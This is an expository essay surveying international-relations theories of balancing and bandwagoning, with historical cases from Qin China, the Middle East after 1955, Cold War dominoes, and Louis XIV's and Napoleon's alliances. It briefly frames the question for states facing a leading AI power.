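# Balancing versus bandwagoning: will states oppose or join a leading AI power?

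## What balancing and bandwagoning mean, and why few states opposed the United States after 1991

Scholars of international relations say that a state balances when it opposes a strong state and bandwagons when it joins one. Most of the debate over which is more common has taken place within realism, the school of thought that explains world politics mainly by power and by the lack of any government above states. Davide Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, traces the question back to a speech by the ancient Athenian orator Demosthenes.

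A leading country's best strategy depends partly on whether other states tend to balance or bandwagon. If they mostly balance, each gain the leader makes pushes more of them into opposition, so it may do better to hold back. If they mostly bandwagon, a show of strength wins the leader friends, which adds to its lead, and a sign of weakness loses them. A rival in second place can expect help if states balance, but if they bandwagon, it has to catch up before its own friends leave. Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, calls the question of which behavior prevails critical to grand strategy and to any definition of vital interests. Governments that cannot match American or Chinese artificial intelligence now face a version of the choice between balancing and bandwagoning.

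### The terms

External balancing means allying with others against a strong or threatening state. Internal balancing means building up one's own strength. Christopher McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, treats internal balancing as one of the ways states try to survive when a rival threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful. Buck-passing means leaving the work of opposing a threat to others, and hedging means keeping ties with both rivals to avoid depending on either. Buck-passing and hedging are hard to identify from outside. For example, a government may do nothing because it is passing the buck or because it sees no danger.

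The two best-known theorists of balancing and bandwagoning define the terms differently. For Kenneth Waltz, states balance against power, and they bandwagon when they join the stronger side. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), defines both terms by threat instead. A state balances when it allies with others against the most threatening state, and it bandwagons when it aligns with that state. The most threatening state need not be the strongest, since Walt also considers how near it is, how well armed it is for attack and how hostile it seems.

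The same alliance can be balancing under one definition and bandwagoning under the other. Western European governments sided with the United States in the Cold War, although it was richer than the Soviet Union. That was bandwagoning if Waltz's definition is read literally, but balancing under Walt's, because the Soviet army was the nearer danger. Schweller uses a third definition of bandwagoning, joining the likely winner, usually for gain. Anyone who counts cases of bandwagoning therefore has to say which definition they are using.

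### Waltz's argument

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from two assumptions. The first is that states live in anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of a higher authority rather than chaos, so a state under attack can't count on anyone to enforce its rights. The second is that states want to survive, since their other goals depend on it. Waltz concludes that power is a means and not an end. A state that wanted power above all would join the strongest side and share the winnings, but a state that puts safety first has to consider what the strongest side will do after it wins. Secondary states therefore prefer the weaker coalition if they are free to choose.

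Waltz contrasts competition between states with a party's choice of leader. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the others lend their support, because losing does not put their lives at risk and the winner has jobs to give out. Among states, the winner may go on to threaten the others.

Suppose states A, B and C have powers of 50, 30 and 20, and C must choose whether to side with A or B. If C joins A, their side leads by 70 to 30. A would have won anyway, by 50 to 30, so it owes C little. Once B is defeated, C faces a state at least two and a half times as powerful as itself and has no other state to turn to. If C joins B instead, the sides are even at 50 each. C gives up a near-certain victory but keeps its bargaining power, because B cannot hold out without it and A has a motive to bid for its support.

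The result depends on the numbers, and Waltz adds the condition that the weaker coalition must become strong enough to deter an attack. If the powers of A, B and C are 60, 25 and 15, B and C together have 40 against A's 60. C's help no longer saves B, and joining A or keeping out of sight starts to look prudent. If the powers are 40, 38 and 22, B can nearly hold A off alone, so C is tempted to pass the buck to B. The argument for balancing is strongest when C's support determines whether the coalition can deter A.

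Waltz's balance-of-power theory predicts less than many of its critics and some of its supporters have assumed. Waltz wanted to explain why balances of power keep recurring, and held that the results of states' actions "may not be foreshadowed in any of the actors' motives". The theory describes a tendency of the whole system, so a given state may fail to balance at a given moment, for instance because domestic politics gets in the way. Waltz admitted that this left his predictions indeterminate, and he looked for support in cases where one would not ordinarily expect balancing, such as the 1894 alliance between republican France and tsarist Russia.

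In *Reckless States and Realism*, the realist John Mearsheimer is not persuaded that a theory can predict international outcomes without predicting what states do. He argues that the actions of great powers largely determine those outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict the actions can hardly be relied on to predict the outcomes.

The wars against Napoleon partly answer Mearsheimer's complaint. Many states joined France, out of fear or for territory, while Austria fought almost alone in 1809, as did Russia in 1812. More states bandwagoned than balanced, but Fiammenghi points out that the choices of Denmark or Saxony had little effect on French security, while those of Austria, Britain and Russia repeatedly put it at risk. This supports the idea that a balance can form without uniform behaviour, because a few determined states can restore it. It does not explain why Russia and Britain fought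 on when others gave in. Fiammenghi also finds two versions of the claim in Waltz's book, one about outcomes and one about the behaviour that competition forces on states, with no sign of which Waltz meant to defend.

### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided an unusually clean test of Waltz's theory that states balance against power, because it left only one superpower, a distribution of power that scholars call unipolar. The gap between the United States and other states then widened. John Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002) reports that the American economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, against 15 percent for the European Union and 9 percent for Japan. By the end of the decade, the United States was paying for roughly 80 percent of the world's military research and development.

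In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz forecast that states would balance against the United States. He called unipolarity the least durable international configuration because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about how a dominant power will behave later, even if it acts with restraint now. His precedents were the coalitions against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He acknowledged that he could predict from the theory that a disrupted balance would return, but not when.

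Ten years later, states had done little to balance against the United States. Russian and Chinese leaders complained about American dominance when they met, but they formed no alliance and mobilised no forces together. NATO and the American alliance with Japan continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their members reaffirmed them. Ikenberry quotes Walt, who found it "striking how half-hearted and ineffective these efforts are". He also quotes Michael Mastanduno, who thought many European and Asian governments worried less that the United States was overbearing than that it might gradually disengage.

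Forecasts with dates are more useful because they are easier to refute. Christopher Layne argued in 1993 that new great powers would rise and end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he wrote that his and Waltz's predictions from those years were "obviously" wrong. He stood by the reasoning and suggested that China's rise might be slowly bearing it out. That may be right, but a theory that allows fifteen or thirty years for a reaction gives a government little to plan with. One of Waltz's narrower forecasts has held up better. He warned that NATO's expansion was pushing Russia towards China, and in 2022 the two countries declared a partnership with "no limits", though they did not sign a mutual defence treaty.

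William Wohlforth argued in a 1999 article, which both Waltz and Fiammenghi discuss, that the reaction was weak because the American lead was too large to oppose. If states could balance without difficulty, a dominant state would need more than half of all great-power capabilities to hold off the others combined. But allies quarrel over who leads and who pays, and each would like another to go first, so a dominant state can be safe with less than half. Wohlforth added that the possible challengers were close to one another and far from the United States, so any that armed itself would alarm its neighbours before it alarmed the United States. Waltz noticed something similar in Europe. He quoted a European diplomat who could accept American leadership but not that of another European country, and conceded that a hegemon (a state that dominates its system) may suppress balancing among the states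 it leads.

Walt argues that few states opposed the United States because most did not see it as a threat to them, however powerful it was. Ikenberry's volume offers other possible explanations, including nuclear weapons, the spread of democracy and capitalism, and the benefits American power brought other states, such as calmer regional rivalries and access to a large market.

Others replied that states were balancing by quieter means. In 2005 Robert Pape and T. V. Paul described this as "soft balancing", the use of diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to delay or frustrate a dominant state without challenging it militarily. In the standard example, France, Germany and Russia resisted the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, largely through the United Nations. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth objected that governments have always obstructed policies they dislike, often for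 commercial or domestic reasons. This is a serious objection, because if every refusal counts as balancing, no behaviour could show that balancing is absent. The term is useful only for actions meant to limit the leading state's power, and there is little evidence of that aim.

There is a firmer reason to think that anti-American alliances were the wrong thing to look for. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that great powers over the past two centuries have typically avoided alliances but have consistently balanced internally, by arming and by copying their rivals' military advances. On that record, China's long military build-up was the thing to watch after 1991. But the build-up is an ambiguous sign of balancing, because a country whose economy grows that fast would probably buy more weapons anyway, and more weapons alone do not show whom they are for.

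The period after 1991 does little to show which of the main explanations is right. For most of the 1990s the United States had an enormous lead and also posed little danger to the other great powers, so Wohlforth and Walt both expected little balancing. The invasion of Iraq is a slightly better test, because American conduct changed sharply while the lead stayed about the same. Other states opposed the invasion diplomatically but formed no military coalition against the United States, which fits Wohlforth's explanation. It also fits Walt's, if the invasion threatened neither France nor Germany.

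### Two thousand years of systems, and five centuries of coalitions

Several explanations could each account for why few states opposed the United States after 1991, so more cases are needed to choose between them. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked beyond modern Europe, from which theorists had drawn most of their examples. Specialists wrote eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years to test whether states opposed a rising hegemon and whether the system stayed balanced. They found no general tendency towards balance. The companion volume, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), covers ancient Greece, India and China, the rise of Rome, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

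China is the starkest example of balancing failing. Over several centuries its competing states shrank to seven, and in 221 BC one of them, Qin, finished conquering the other six. The six had formed coalitions against Qin, but members defected or made separate deals, while Qin learned to govern and tax the territory it took. A conqueror that can absorb territory this way grows stronger with each conquest, and its remaining opponents have less power to combine.

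Eight cases are few, and they were chosen partly because they differ from Europe, but they are enough to refute a claim of universal tendency. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Daniel Nexon (2009) also concluded, from four books on the subject, that the stronger versions of the theory do not survive. He thought a weak version might, but only if it separated the mechanisms Waltz described from Waltz's predictions about the system.

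Balancing theory still has its strongest support in Europe, but even there, great powers combined systematically only against leading land powers that were close to dominance. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied great-power coalitions in Europe from 1495 to 1999. In their 2005 article, as Fiammenghi summarises it, the other great powers began to balance against a leading continental state once it held about a third of the system's military resources. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, stress that great powers did not systematically combine against leading land powers below that threshold.

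*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compared coalitions in Europe with coalitions in the global maritime system over the same five centuries. It found that states often balanced against the leading power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. As sea power became more concentrated, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against the leader, and great powers allied with it more often, and in larger groups, than against it.

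Levy and Thompson argue that great powers fear a large army next door more than a leading navy, because an army can seize territory and replace a government and a navy cannot. A leading sea power usually has a smaller army, and it built its fleet to protect trade. Other great powers may resent its terms, but Levy and Thompson consider this resentment slight compared with the fear of invasion. Those powers also have reasons to join it: support against a dangerous land power, access to its trading system, or a share of the spoils in a coming war. Levy and Thompson extend the argument to states that lead in air and space power, including the United States, so they don't find it puzzling that few states opposed it after 1991.

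Fiammenghi doubts the maritime half. The data include Portugal and the Netherlands among the leading global powers, but neither ever came close to dominating anyone, so the great powers had little reason to unite against them. Without those two, the finding rests mostly on Britain and the United States. Both fit the pattern, but two cases are weak support for a general law. Levy and Thompson themselves cautioned in 2007 that the arrangements behind these patterns probably do not carry over to other systems.

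### The security curve

Fiammenghi tries to explain both balancing and its absence with a single curve relating a state's share of power to its security, meaning its chance of survival. The curve builds on Waltz's remark that a state that is too weak may invite attack, while one that is too strong may drive others to arm and combine against it. Security therefore rises with power, peaks and then falls. Fiammenghi adds a third stage, in which security rises again as the state's share of power continues to grow.

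At first, a growing state becomes a more useful ally, and its rivals do not yet find it worthwhile to organise against it. Then its security gains shrink. Its allies already feel safe from their enemies and begin to resent its control over them, so some leave. Neutral states see what its complete victory would mean for them and side against it. Fiammenghi calls the point where the state's security peaks the security threshold. Past it, more power means less security. If the state keeps growing, it may reach an "absolute" threshold beyond which no coalition could beat it. Opposition is then useless, and the others bandwagon, in Waltz's sense of joining the stronger side.

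Fiammenghi provisionally sets the first threshold at one-third, Levy and Thompson's figure for continental Europe. The absolute threshold would be 50 percent of the system's military capabilities by simple arithmetic, but he lowers it to about 45 to allow for the inefficiency of alliances. Even this small reduction assumes that a coalition holding the other 55 percent would lose nearly a fifth of its strength to poor coordination.

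For the three states with powers of 50, 30 and 20, the curve implies that C should join A, which is the opposite of Waltz's answer. A, the leader, is past 45, and B and C's combined power would in practice be less than their nominal 50. The answer therefore depends largely on how well a coalition works together.

Fiammenghi argues that the United States had already passed the absolute threshold, and had done so in an unusual way. The Soviet Union kept a rough balance for decades and then collapsed, so the United States jumped across the dangerous middle range of power without having to fight its way through. This account answers Levy and Thompson, who ask anyone attributing the lack of opposition to the size of American power why no state stopped the United States as it rose.

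Fiammenghi's argument is weak on measurement. He takes the claim that the United States had crossed the threshold from Brooks and Wohlforth, and gives no measured share to support it. Unless someone fixes the thresholds in advance, the curve can fit any result, because the leader can be placed in the middle if states balance and near one of the ends if they do not. He concedes that the one-third figure may look arbitrary and that the threshold should be higher when there are only two great powers.

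Fiammenghi's curve differs from Walt's explanation in one prediction, which concerns a leader that weakens but behaves as before. If the leader's share slips from 50 percent to 40, Fiammenghi expects it to meet more resistance, because opposition again has a chance. For Walt, the weaker leader is if anything less of a threat and should meet less resistance. Levy and Thompson's findings on sea power fit the curve better, since coalitions against the leading sea power were more frequent and larger when sea power was less concentrated.

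## The Middle East from 1955 to 1979, and the Cold War fear of falling dominoes

Stephen Walt set out balance-of-threat theory in a 1985 article and tested it two years later in *The Origins of Alliances*, mainly on the Middle East. As part of his evidence that states balance against threats and not power alone, he noted that some coalitions grew far larger than a balance of power required. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) points out that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1 in the Second World War. The Cold War was also lopsided in America's favour. In 1950 the United States alone produced about 40 percent of gross world product, compared with 13.5 percent for the Soviet Union.

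### Four sources of threat

*The Origins of Alliances* (Slantchev, 2001), a review named after Walt's book, summarises Walt's history of the Middle East, which has examples of all four sources of threat in his theory.

Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces. Egypt had the largest population of any Arab state, so its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could plausibly try to lead the others. Proximity matters because a neighbour can do more harm than a distant power. Walt found that governments in the region cared little about the balance between the superpowers and allied mostly in response to one another. Offensive capability is the means to attack. Israel routed the Arab armies in six days in 1967, and Egypt and Syria then relied more on Soviet support. Intentions matter too. Egypt's propaganda against Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria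 had left it isolated by 1962.

Egypt after Nasser is a good case for separating the effects of intentions from those of power. After Nasser died in 1970, his successor, Anwar Sadat, dropped the bid to dominate the Arab world. Egypt was still the largest Arab state, but by 1973 it had formed what Walt considers the first effective Arab alliance against Israel. Power alone could still partly explain the alliance, since the defeat of 1967 had made Egypt weaker as well as less ambitious.

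The war in Ukraine is a clearer case. The Quincy Institute's *Friends in Need*, written a year after Russia's 2022 invasion, argues that the Western response confirms that states balance against threats rather than power. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, which was already much stronger than Russia. This was balancing by Walt's definition but bandwagoning by Waltz's.

### How Walt counted

Walt identified 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, involving 86 decisions by individual states. He counted informal security cooperation as well as treaties. For each decision, he had to judge which threat the government faced, which outside state was the most dangerous, and whether the government had allied with that state or with one of its opponents.

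Saudi Arabia changed sides between 1955 and 1957, but both choices count as balancing because the main threat had changed. In 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, an alliance with Britain, Turkey, Iran and Pakistan, and sought to lead the Arab world. Saudi Arabia feared the pact and sided with Egypt against Iraq. Egypt then emerged from the 1956 Suez crisis as the dominant Arab state, which made it the greater danger to its neighbours. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan switched from Egypt's side to Iraq's.

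Other explanations also fit the 1957 decision. Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Iraq were all monarchies, and Nasser's movement was hostile to kings. The United States had also just announced the Eisenhower Doctrine, which offered Middle Eastern governments aid against communism. Shared monarchy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Saudi Arabia and Iraq were also monarchies in 1955, when they were rivals. American encouragement was new, so it could help explain the change.

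Walt concluded that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. This result depends on his judgments about who threatened whom, some of which are hard to make. *Literature Review* (2011) quotes James Morrow, who mentions Jordan's alignment with Egypt shortly before the 1967 war as one of Walt's cases of bandwagoning. Egypt had been conducting a propaganda campaign against Jordan, so the label is reasonable. But if King Hussein of Jordan feared Israel more than Egypt, he was balancing against Israel.

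Morrow also doubts that the overall result is surprising, because allies have to agree on something and a state seldom has much in common with a government that is threatening it. Schweller similarly objects that Walt's choice of cases favours balancing.

The result also may not apply elsewhere. Glenn Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, balance, and stability*, notes Walt's own observation that the Middle East was a regional system in a world with two superpowers, and that its states preferred a superpower's support to a neighbour's. A threatened government could usually get help from the United States or the Soviet Union. That made balancing easier than it would be for a small state with one great power nearby and no other willing to help.

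### When Walt expects bandwagoning, and what ideology and aid can do

Walt expects more bandwagoning under three conditions:

- The state is weak, so it would add little to a defensive coalition but could still suffer for joining one.
- No useful allies are available.
- A war is nearly decided, so opposing the likely winner has little point.

Jordan met the first condition in 1955 and 1956, when Nasser used the appeal of Arab nationalism to intimidate its government into accepting his leadership. As Walt's second condition implies, Jordan broke away in 1957, once Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United States offered an alternative. Its case suggests that a weak state's submission may last only until another protector appears.

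Ideology had a modest effect on alliances, most visibly in the superpowers' choice of partners, especially the Soviet Union's preference for "progressive" governments. Among Arab states, shared ideology could divide governments. Pan-Arabism called for a single Arab nation, which raised the question of who would lead it. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, but a military coup in Damascus ended the union in 1961. In 1963 Egypt, Syria and Iraq agreed to unite, but that plan collapsed within months. The monarchies cooperated more easily because no king's claim to rule required another king to step down.

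Walt also found that foreign aid had little effect on alignment by itself. Governments usually took aid from states whose aims they already shared, and they kept much of their freedom afterwards. The Soviet Union armed Egypt but could not control Nasser. Sadat broke with Moscow despite its military help, restored relations in time for the 1973 war, and then aligned with the United States. Slantchev lists Walt's reasons why patrons had so little leverage. A client could turn to the other superpower, usually cared more about the issue in dispute than the patron did, and needed the patron's advice less as the aid made it stronger. The patron often valued the client too much to cut it off, and its own domestic politics made aid hard to adjust.

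Walt allows that a supplier has more influence if it has a monopoly on something important, if the client depends on it far more than it depends on the client, if it cares more about the outcome than the client does, and if it can raise or lower the supply at will. These conditions rarely all held at once in the Middle East, where the superpowers competed to supply the same weapons.

### Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan

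Walt's 1988 study extended the test to four states in Southwest Asia. Iran and Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, so fear might have led them to accommodate it.

Iran at first accommodated the Soviet Union. In 1946 the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, agreed to an oil deal with Moscow and brought three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party into his cabinet, while Soviet-backed separatists held parts of the north. Qavam and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador what help they could expect and received cautious answers. In October the Shah nevertheless ordered the Tudeh ministers out. The United States announced an arms sale eleven days later, and the Iranian government later restored its authority in the north. Walt takes this as evidence that threatened states may resist without a firm guarantee, though he acknowledges that several historians give more credit to the ambassador's private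 encouragement.

In the same year, Turkey rejected a Soviet proposal for joint control of the Turkish Straits and said it would fight alone if necessary. It later joined NATO. India tried to stay outside both blocs, and its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, hoped for good relations with China. After China defeated India in a border war in 1962, India received $92 million worth of arms from the United States by 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union by May 1964. Pakistan, whose main enemy was India, drew on American and Chinese support.

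Most of this fits the theory well, though Walt again had to interpret motives. Turkey moved towards the Allies late in the Second World War, as Germany weakened, which looks like joining the winner. Walt treats it as balancing because Turkey wanted British or American support against the Soviet Union. His reading of Turkish fears is plausible, but it shows how easily an analyst can reclassify apparent bandwagoning as balancing by naming a different threat.

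Walt also softened the distinction between balancing and bandwagoning. According to Snyder, Walt treated them as ideal types in his 1988 article and said that a state can align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other. This describes real governments better, but it makes balancing harder to tell from hedging.

### Threats from inside the country

Several critics thought Walt should have looked for threats to rulers inside their own states. Deborah Larson argued that states in similar international positions chose differently because some rulers were less secure at home than others. A weak regime that joins a threatening great power may end that power's support for rebels, obtain economic help and discourage domestic rivals.

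In Steven David's version, "omnibalancing", leaders want to stay in power, so they align against whatever most endangers their rule, whether it comes from abroad or at home. If a foreign state is arming rebels who could overthrow the government, the government may befriend that state so that it stops helping them. The ruler is then balancing against the rebels, the more dangerous enemy, even though the alignment looks like bandwagoning. David explained Egypt's move to the United States and Ethiopia's move to the Soviet Union in the 1970s this way. Jordan's choice in 1967 may be another example, if Hussein feared that his own subjects would turn on him for staying out of the war.

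Jack Levy and Michael Barnett put more weight on resources. They studied Egypt from 1962 to 1973 and argued that Third World leaders often form alliances to get money and weapons, which they need for domestic purposes as well as defence.

Schweller, who also criticizes Walt, thinks Walt can answer most of this criticism. Regimes with feeble institutions and little ability to raise resources are weak states, and Walt already expects weak states to bandwagon more. Omnibalancing keeps the idea that governments oppose the greatest danger to their survival. Walt had also tested whether aid bought allies and found little evidence that it did.

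Walt's theory is about dangers to the state, while David's is about dangers to its leaders. If a threat to either can count, as the reply to David allows, an analyst can almost always find one that makes an alignment look like balancing. In *The power of power politics*, John Vasquez argues more broadly that realists have produced so many variants of balancing theory that some variant will fit whatever states do. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, replied that disagreement among realists is not a sign of decay. He is right that one theory's failure need not discredit related theories, but each theory still has to specify in advance which threat should determine a state's alignment.

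Later work gives some support to the critics who stress domestic politics. Visser (2020), in *The Complexity of Alliance Formation*, a master's thesis on the Gulf crisis of 1990, found that seven of the eight states it studied faced internal threats as well as the threat from Iraq. This is weak evidence, because many governments face unrest or economic trouble whichever side they choose. Carter (2022), in *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, tested statistically when weak states ally with aggressors, and found that they allied with neighbouring aggressors when they faced an external threat, and especially during domestic strife. Walt's theory can accommodate the importance of weakness and proximity, but the effect of domestic strife is what Larson and David would predict. That effect suggests that knowing the military threats a fragile government faces is not enough to forecast what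 it will do.

### Domino reasoning

If states tend to join whoever is winning, one defection can lead to others. Statesmen reasoned this way long before they talked about dominoes. Schweller quotes the count-duke of Olivares, who directed Spanish policy in 1635 and feared that losing Milan, Flanders or Germany would lead to losing the rest of the monarchy. In 1947 Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, warned the American cabinet that Russian control of Greece would affect Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe. President Dwight Eisenhower introduced the domino image in April 1954, comparing Indochina to the first in a row. He thought its loss could lead to the loss of Burma, Thailand, Malaya and Indonesia, and endanger Japan and Australia.

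This belief made distant places seem vital. Walt's *Introduction* to *The Origins of Alliances* quotes Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, as saying that if America's pledge proved worthless, "the structure of peace would crumble". On that view, the United States had to fight in Vietnam partly to keep its allies elsewhere, even if Vietnam itself mattered little.

The domino metaphor covers at least four processes. In conquest, the winner uses its new territory to attack the next state. In subversion, it sends arms or rebels across the border. In a loss of faith, allies elsewhere see a protector abandon another state and doubt that it will defend them. In a voluntary shift, states join the winner because it is winning. Walt wrote in 1991 that, strictly speaking, only the voluntary shift is bandwagoning. Schweller points out that this fits poorly with Walt's usual definition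 of bandwagoning as yielding to pressure.

Conquest and subversion should mostly affect neighbours, and a government can resist them with ordinary defences. A loss of faith in a protector could spread across the world, because all its allies depend on it. Rusk had this last process in mind, but there is little evidence for it. Iran and Turkey both had reason to doubt American protection, and both hedged without joining the Soviet side. After the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, the Shah of Iran concluded that the United States would not come to his aid in an attack. He improved relations with Moscow, but he also increased arms imports, from an average of $146.5 million a year in 1965–70 to $1.15 billion in 1971–77. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey that its allies might not protect it if it invaded Cyprus and the Soviet Union intervened. Turkey also improved relations with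 Moscow, but it stayed in NATO.

Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder's *Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991) collects studies of these beliefs. Snyder observed that defenders of distant commitments have usually feared falling dominoes, while rising challengers have counted on other states to bandwagon. In one chapter, Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders seldom concluded from their victories in the Third World that the United States would give up its main allies. The book uses Walt's definition of bandwagoning throughout, however, so it is better evidence about states giving in to threats than about states joining a winner for gain.

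### Southeast Asia after 1975 and Eastern Europe in 1989

Eisenhower's image of falling dominoes can be tested in Southeast Asia. Communist forces took Cambodia and South Vietnam in April 1975, and Laos by the end of the year. Laos and Cambodia fell through force and subversion, since both had been part of the same war for years and Vietnamese communists had helped the insurgents there. The five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines, did not become communist. Thailand and the Philippines opened relations with China in 1975, and Thailand had most American forces leave by 1976. The five also began to cooperate more closely. When Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, they opposed it diplomatically, and Thailand worked with China against it. The supposed winning side had itself split by then, and China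 attacked Vietnam in 1979.

Defenders of the war, including Singapore's leader Lee Kuan Yew, have argued that it gave these countries time. Their governments were stronger in 1975 than in 1965, and Indonesia's army had destroyed the country's large communist party in between. This is a fair objection to using the events of 1975 as proof that an American withdrawal ten years earlier would have been harmless. But the objection concerns subversion, which better government and policing can remedy. It does not support the claim that American allies would change sides once they saw the United States lose.

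Communist rule did collapse in one country after another in Eastern Europe. Poland's communists lost an election in June 1989 and then control of the government. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans left through it. The Berlin Wall opened in November, and by the end of the year the communist leaders of East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had fallen from power. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that his troops would not rescue them. Each success also showed people in the next country that protest had become less dangerous.

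The rulers of Eastern Europe had needed Soviet protection chiefly against their own citizens, so they fell when they lost it, whereas the American defeat in Vietnam did not bring down Thailand's government. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, did not dissolve until 1991, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO only in 1999. If they joined because they feared Russia, they were balancing in Walt's sense. An alliance that depends on coercion can evidently unravel quickly, but that is a poor guide to how allies who chose their protector will behave.

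For a chain of defections to run between states, most of the following have to hold:

- The first loss changes the next state's situation, either by bringing an enemy closer or by revealing something new about a protector they share.
- The next government is too weak, militarily or at home, to hold out by itself.
- It has no other ally to turn to, as Thailand had China.
- It expects the winner to treat those who join better than those who resist.

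## Europe from Louis XIV to Hitler: states that joined the stronger side for gain

A rising power can attract followers by rewarding them. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all offered money or a neighbour's land to governments that might otherwise have opposed them. Schweller cited these offers to argue that Walt had undercounted bandwagoning.

### Whom Walt counted

Walt's definitions apply only to states under threat, so he left out governments that joined a war to gain a province when nobody had threatened them. Schweller concludes that Walt was therefore bound to find more balancing than bandwagoning. Schweller thinks "capitulation" would be a better word for what Walt calls bandwagoning.

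Walt knew that some states join the stronger side for gain. His examples include Italy's declaration of war on France in 1940 and the Soviet Union's on Japan in 1945. Schweller objects that a theory of how states respond to threats has no proper place for such cases.

Walt's cases are the right sample for studying how threatened states behave, but they cannot support his broader claim, made in 1989, that "balancing behavior predominates in international politics". Schweller proposes the harder test of whether states balance to protect their long-term security when no predatory state threatens them directly.

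Schweller also denies that balancing and bandwagoning are opposites. States balance to avoid losing what they have, which always requires some sacrifice, but they usually bandwagon to get more and expect to sacrifice little. A state's choice therefore depends mostly on whether it likes the existing order. A satisfied state will join the order's defenders even if they are the stronger side, and a dissatisfied one will be drawn to a rising challenger. In 1940 the British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would work to prevent its return.

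### Louis XIV buys the friends of the Dutch

In 1668 England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic formed the Triple Alliance to check French expansion. Within four years Louis XIV had won over England and Sweden with money. In the secret Treaty of Dover (1670), he promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary in return for a joint attack on the Dutch. Sweden changed sides in April 1672. Louis also paid several German rulers, including those of Cologne and Münster, to ally with him. The Holy Roman emperor, Leopold I, agreed to stay neutral.

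Most of these arrangements broke down as the war dragged on. Leopold joined the Dutch side in 1673. England made peace in 1674 without gaining any land on the Scheldt, after Parliament refused to pay for more fighting. Cologne and Münster made peace the same year. Sweden kept its bargain and attacked Brandenburg, which then overran most of Sweden's German territory. Louis made Brandenburg give nearly all of it back in 1679.

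England's choice supports Schweller well. Charles had no pressing reason to fear France in 1670, and the Dutch were England's main commercial rivals. The subsidy also made him less dependent on Parliament, so part of the gain was his rather than England's. The war as a whole also fits Walt, because a coalition formed against France as its armies advanced. The Dutch Republic survived with its territory intact, and France made its main gains at Spain's expense.

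### Napoleon's rewards to Bavaria and Russia

In August 1805 Napoleon promised to take every chance "to augment the power and splendour of the House of Bavaria". In return he got 20,000 Bavarian troops. Bavaria's ruler became a king in 1806 and received the Tyrol from defeated Austria. As Napoleon's ally, Bavaria sent a larger force of some 30,000 men to Russia in 1812, and few came back. In October 1813, a week before Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig, Bavaria changed sides. It gave up the Tyrol but kept its crown and came out of the wars larger than it had entered them.

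Bavaria's motive for joining France is less clear than Schweller suggests. Austria tried to acquire Bavaria in the 1770s and 1780s, and invaded it in September 1805. If the elector feared Austria more than France, he was balancing in Walt's sense, even though he also gained from it.

Russia presents a different difficulty because it joined Napoleon after a defeat. He beat its army at Friedland in June 1807 and met Tsar Alexander I at Tilsit within two weeks. He offered Alexander a frontier on the river Vistula and control of both Finland, which belonged to Sweden, and the Ottoman Empire's European provinces. In exchange, he wanted Russia to join his ban on trade with Britain (the Continental System), press Denmark and Sweden to do the same, and send ships against Gibraltar.

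Russia conquered Finland but did not get the Vistula frontier from Napoleon or most of the Ottoman lands. The trade ban hurt Russia's economy, and Alexander began to abandon the ban at the end of 1810. Napoleon invaded in 1812 and lost. Russia kept Finland and gained most of Napoleon's Polish client state in the peace settlement.

Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, argues that Alexander made a humiliating peace to save his army and his country. He lists ten occasions when continental states left British-led coalitions against France, and he mentions no reward in any of the entries. He attributes eight of the departures to military losses, invasion or the threat of invasion, and the other two to a quarrel over Poland and the accession of an anti-British tsar.

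But a state can leave a coalition without joining the enemy. Defeat explains why Alexander stopped fighting France, but not why he then attacked Sweden or passed up the chance to hold the balance of power when France fought Austria in 1809. Fear and the hope of gain probably both mattered, at different stages. Prussia also wanted to join France. Its foreign minister, Karl von Hardenberg, proposed a three-way alliance with France and Russia that would redraw Europe's borders. Napoleon refused and took a third of Prussia's territory.

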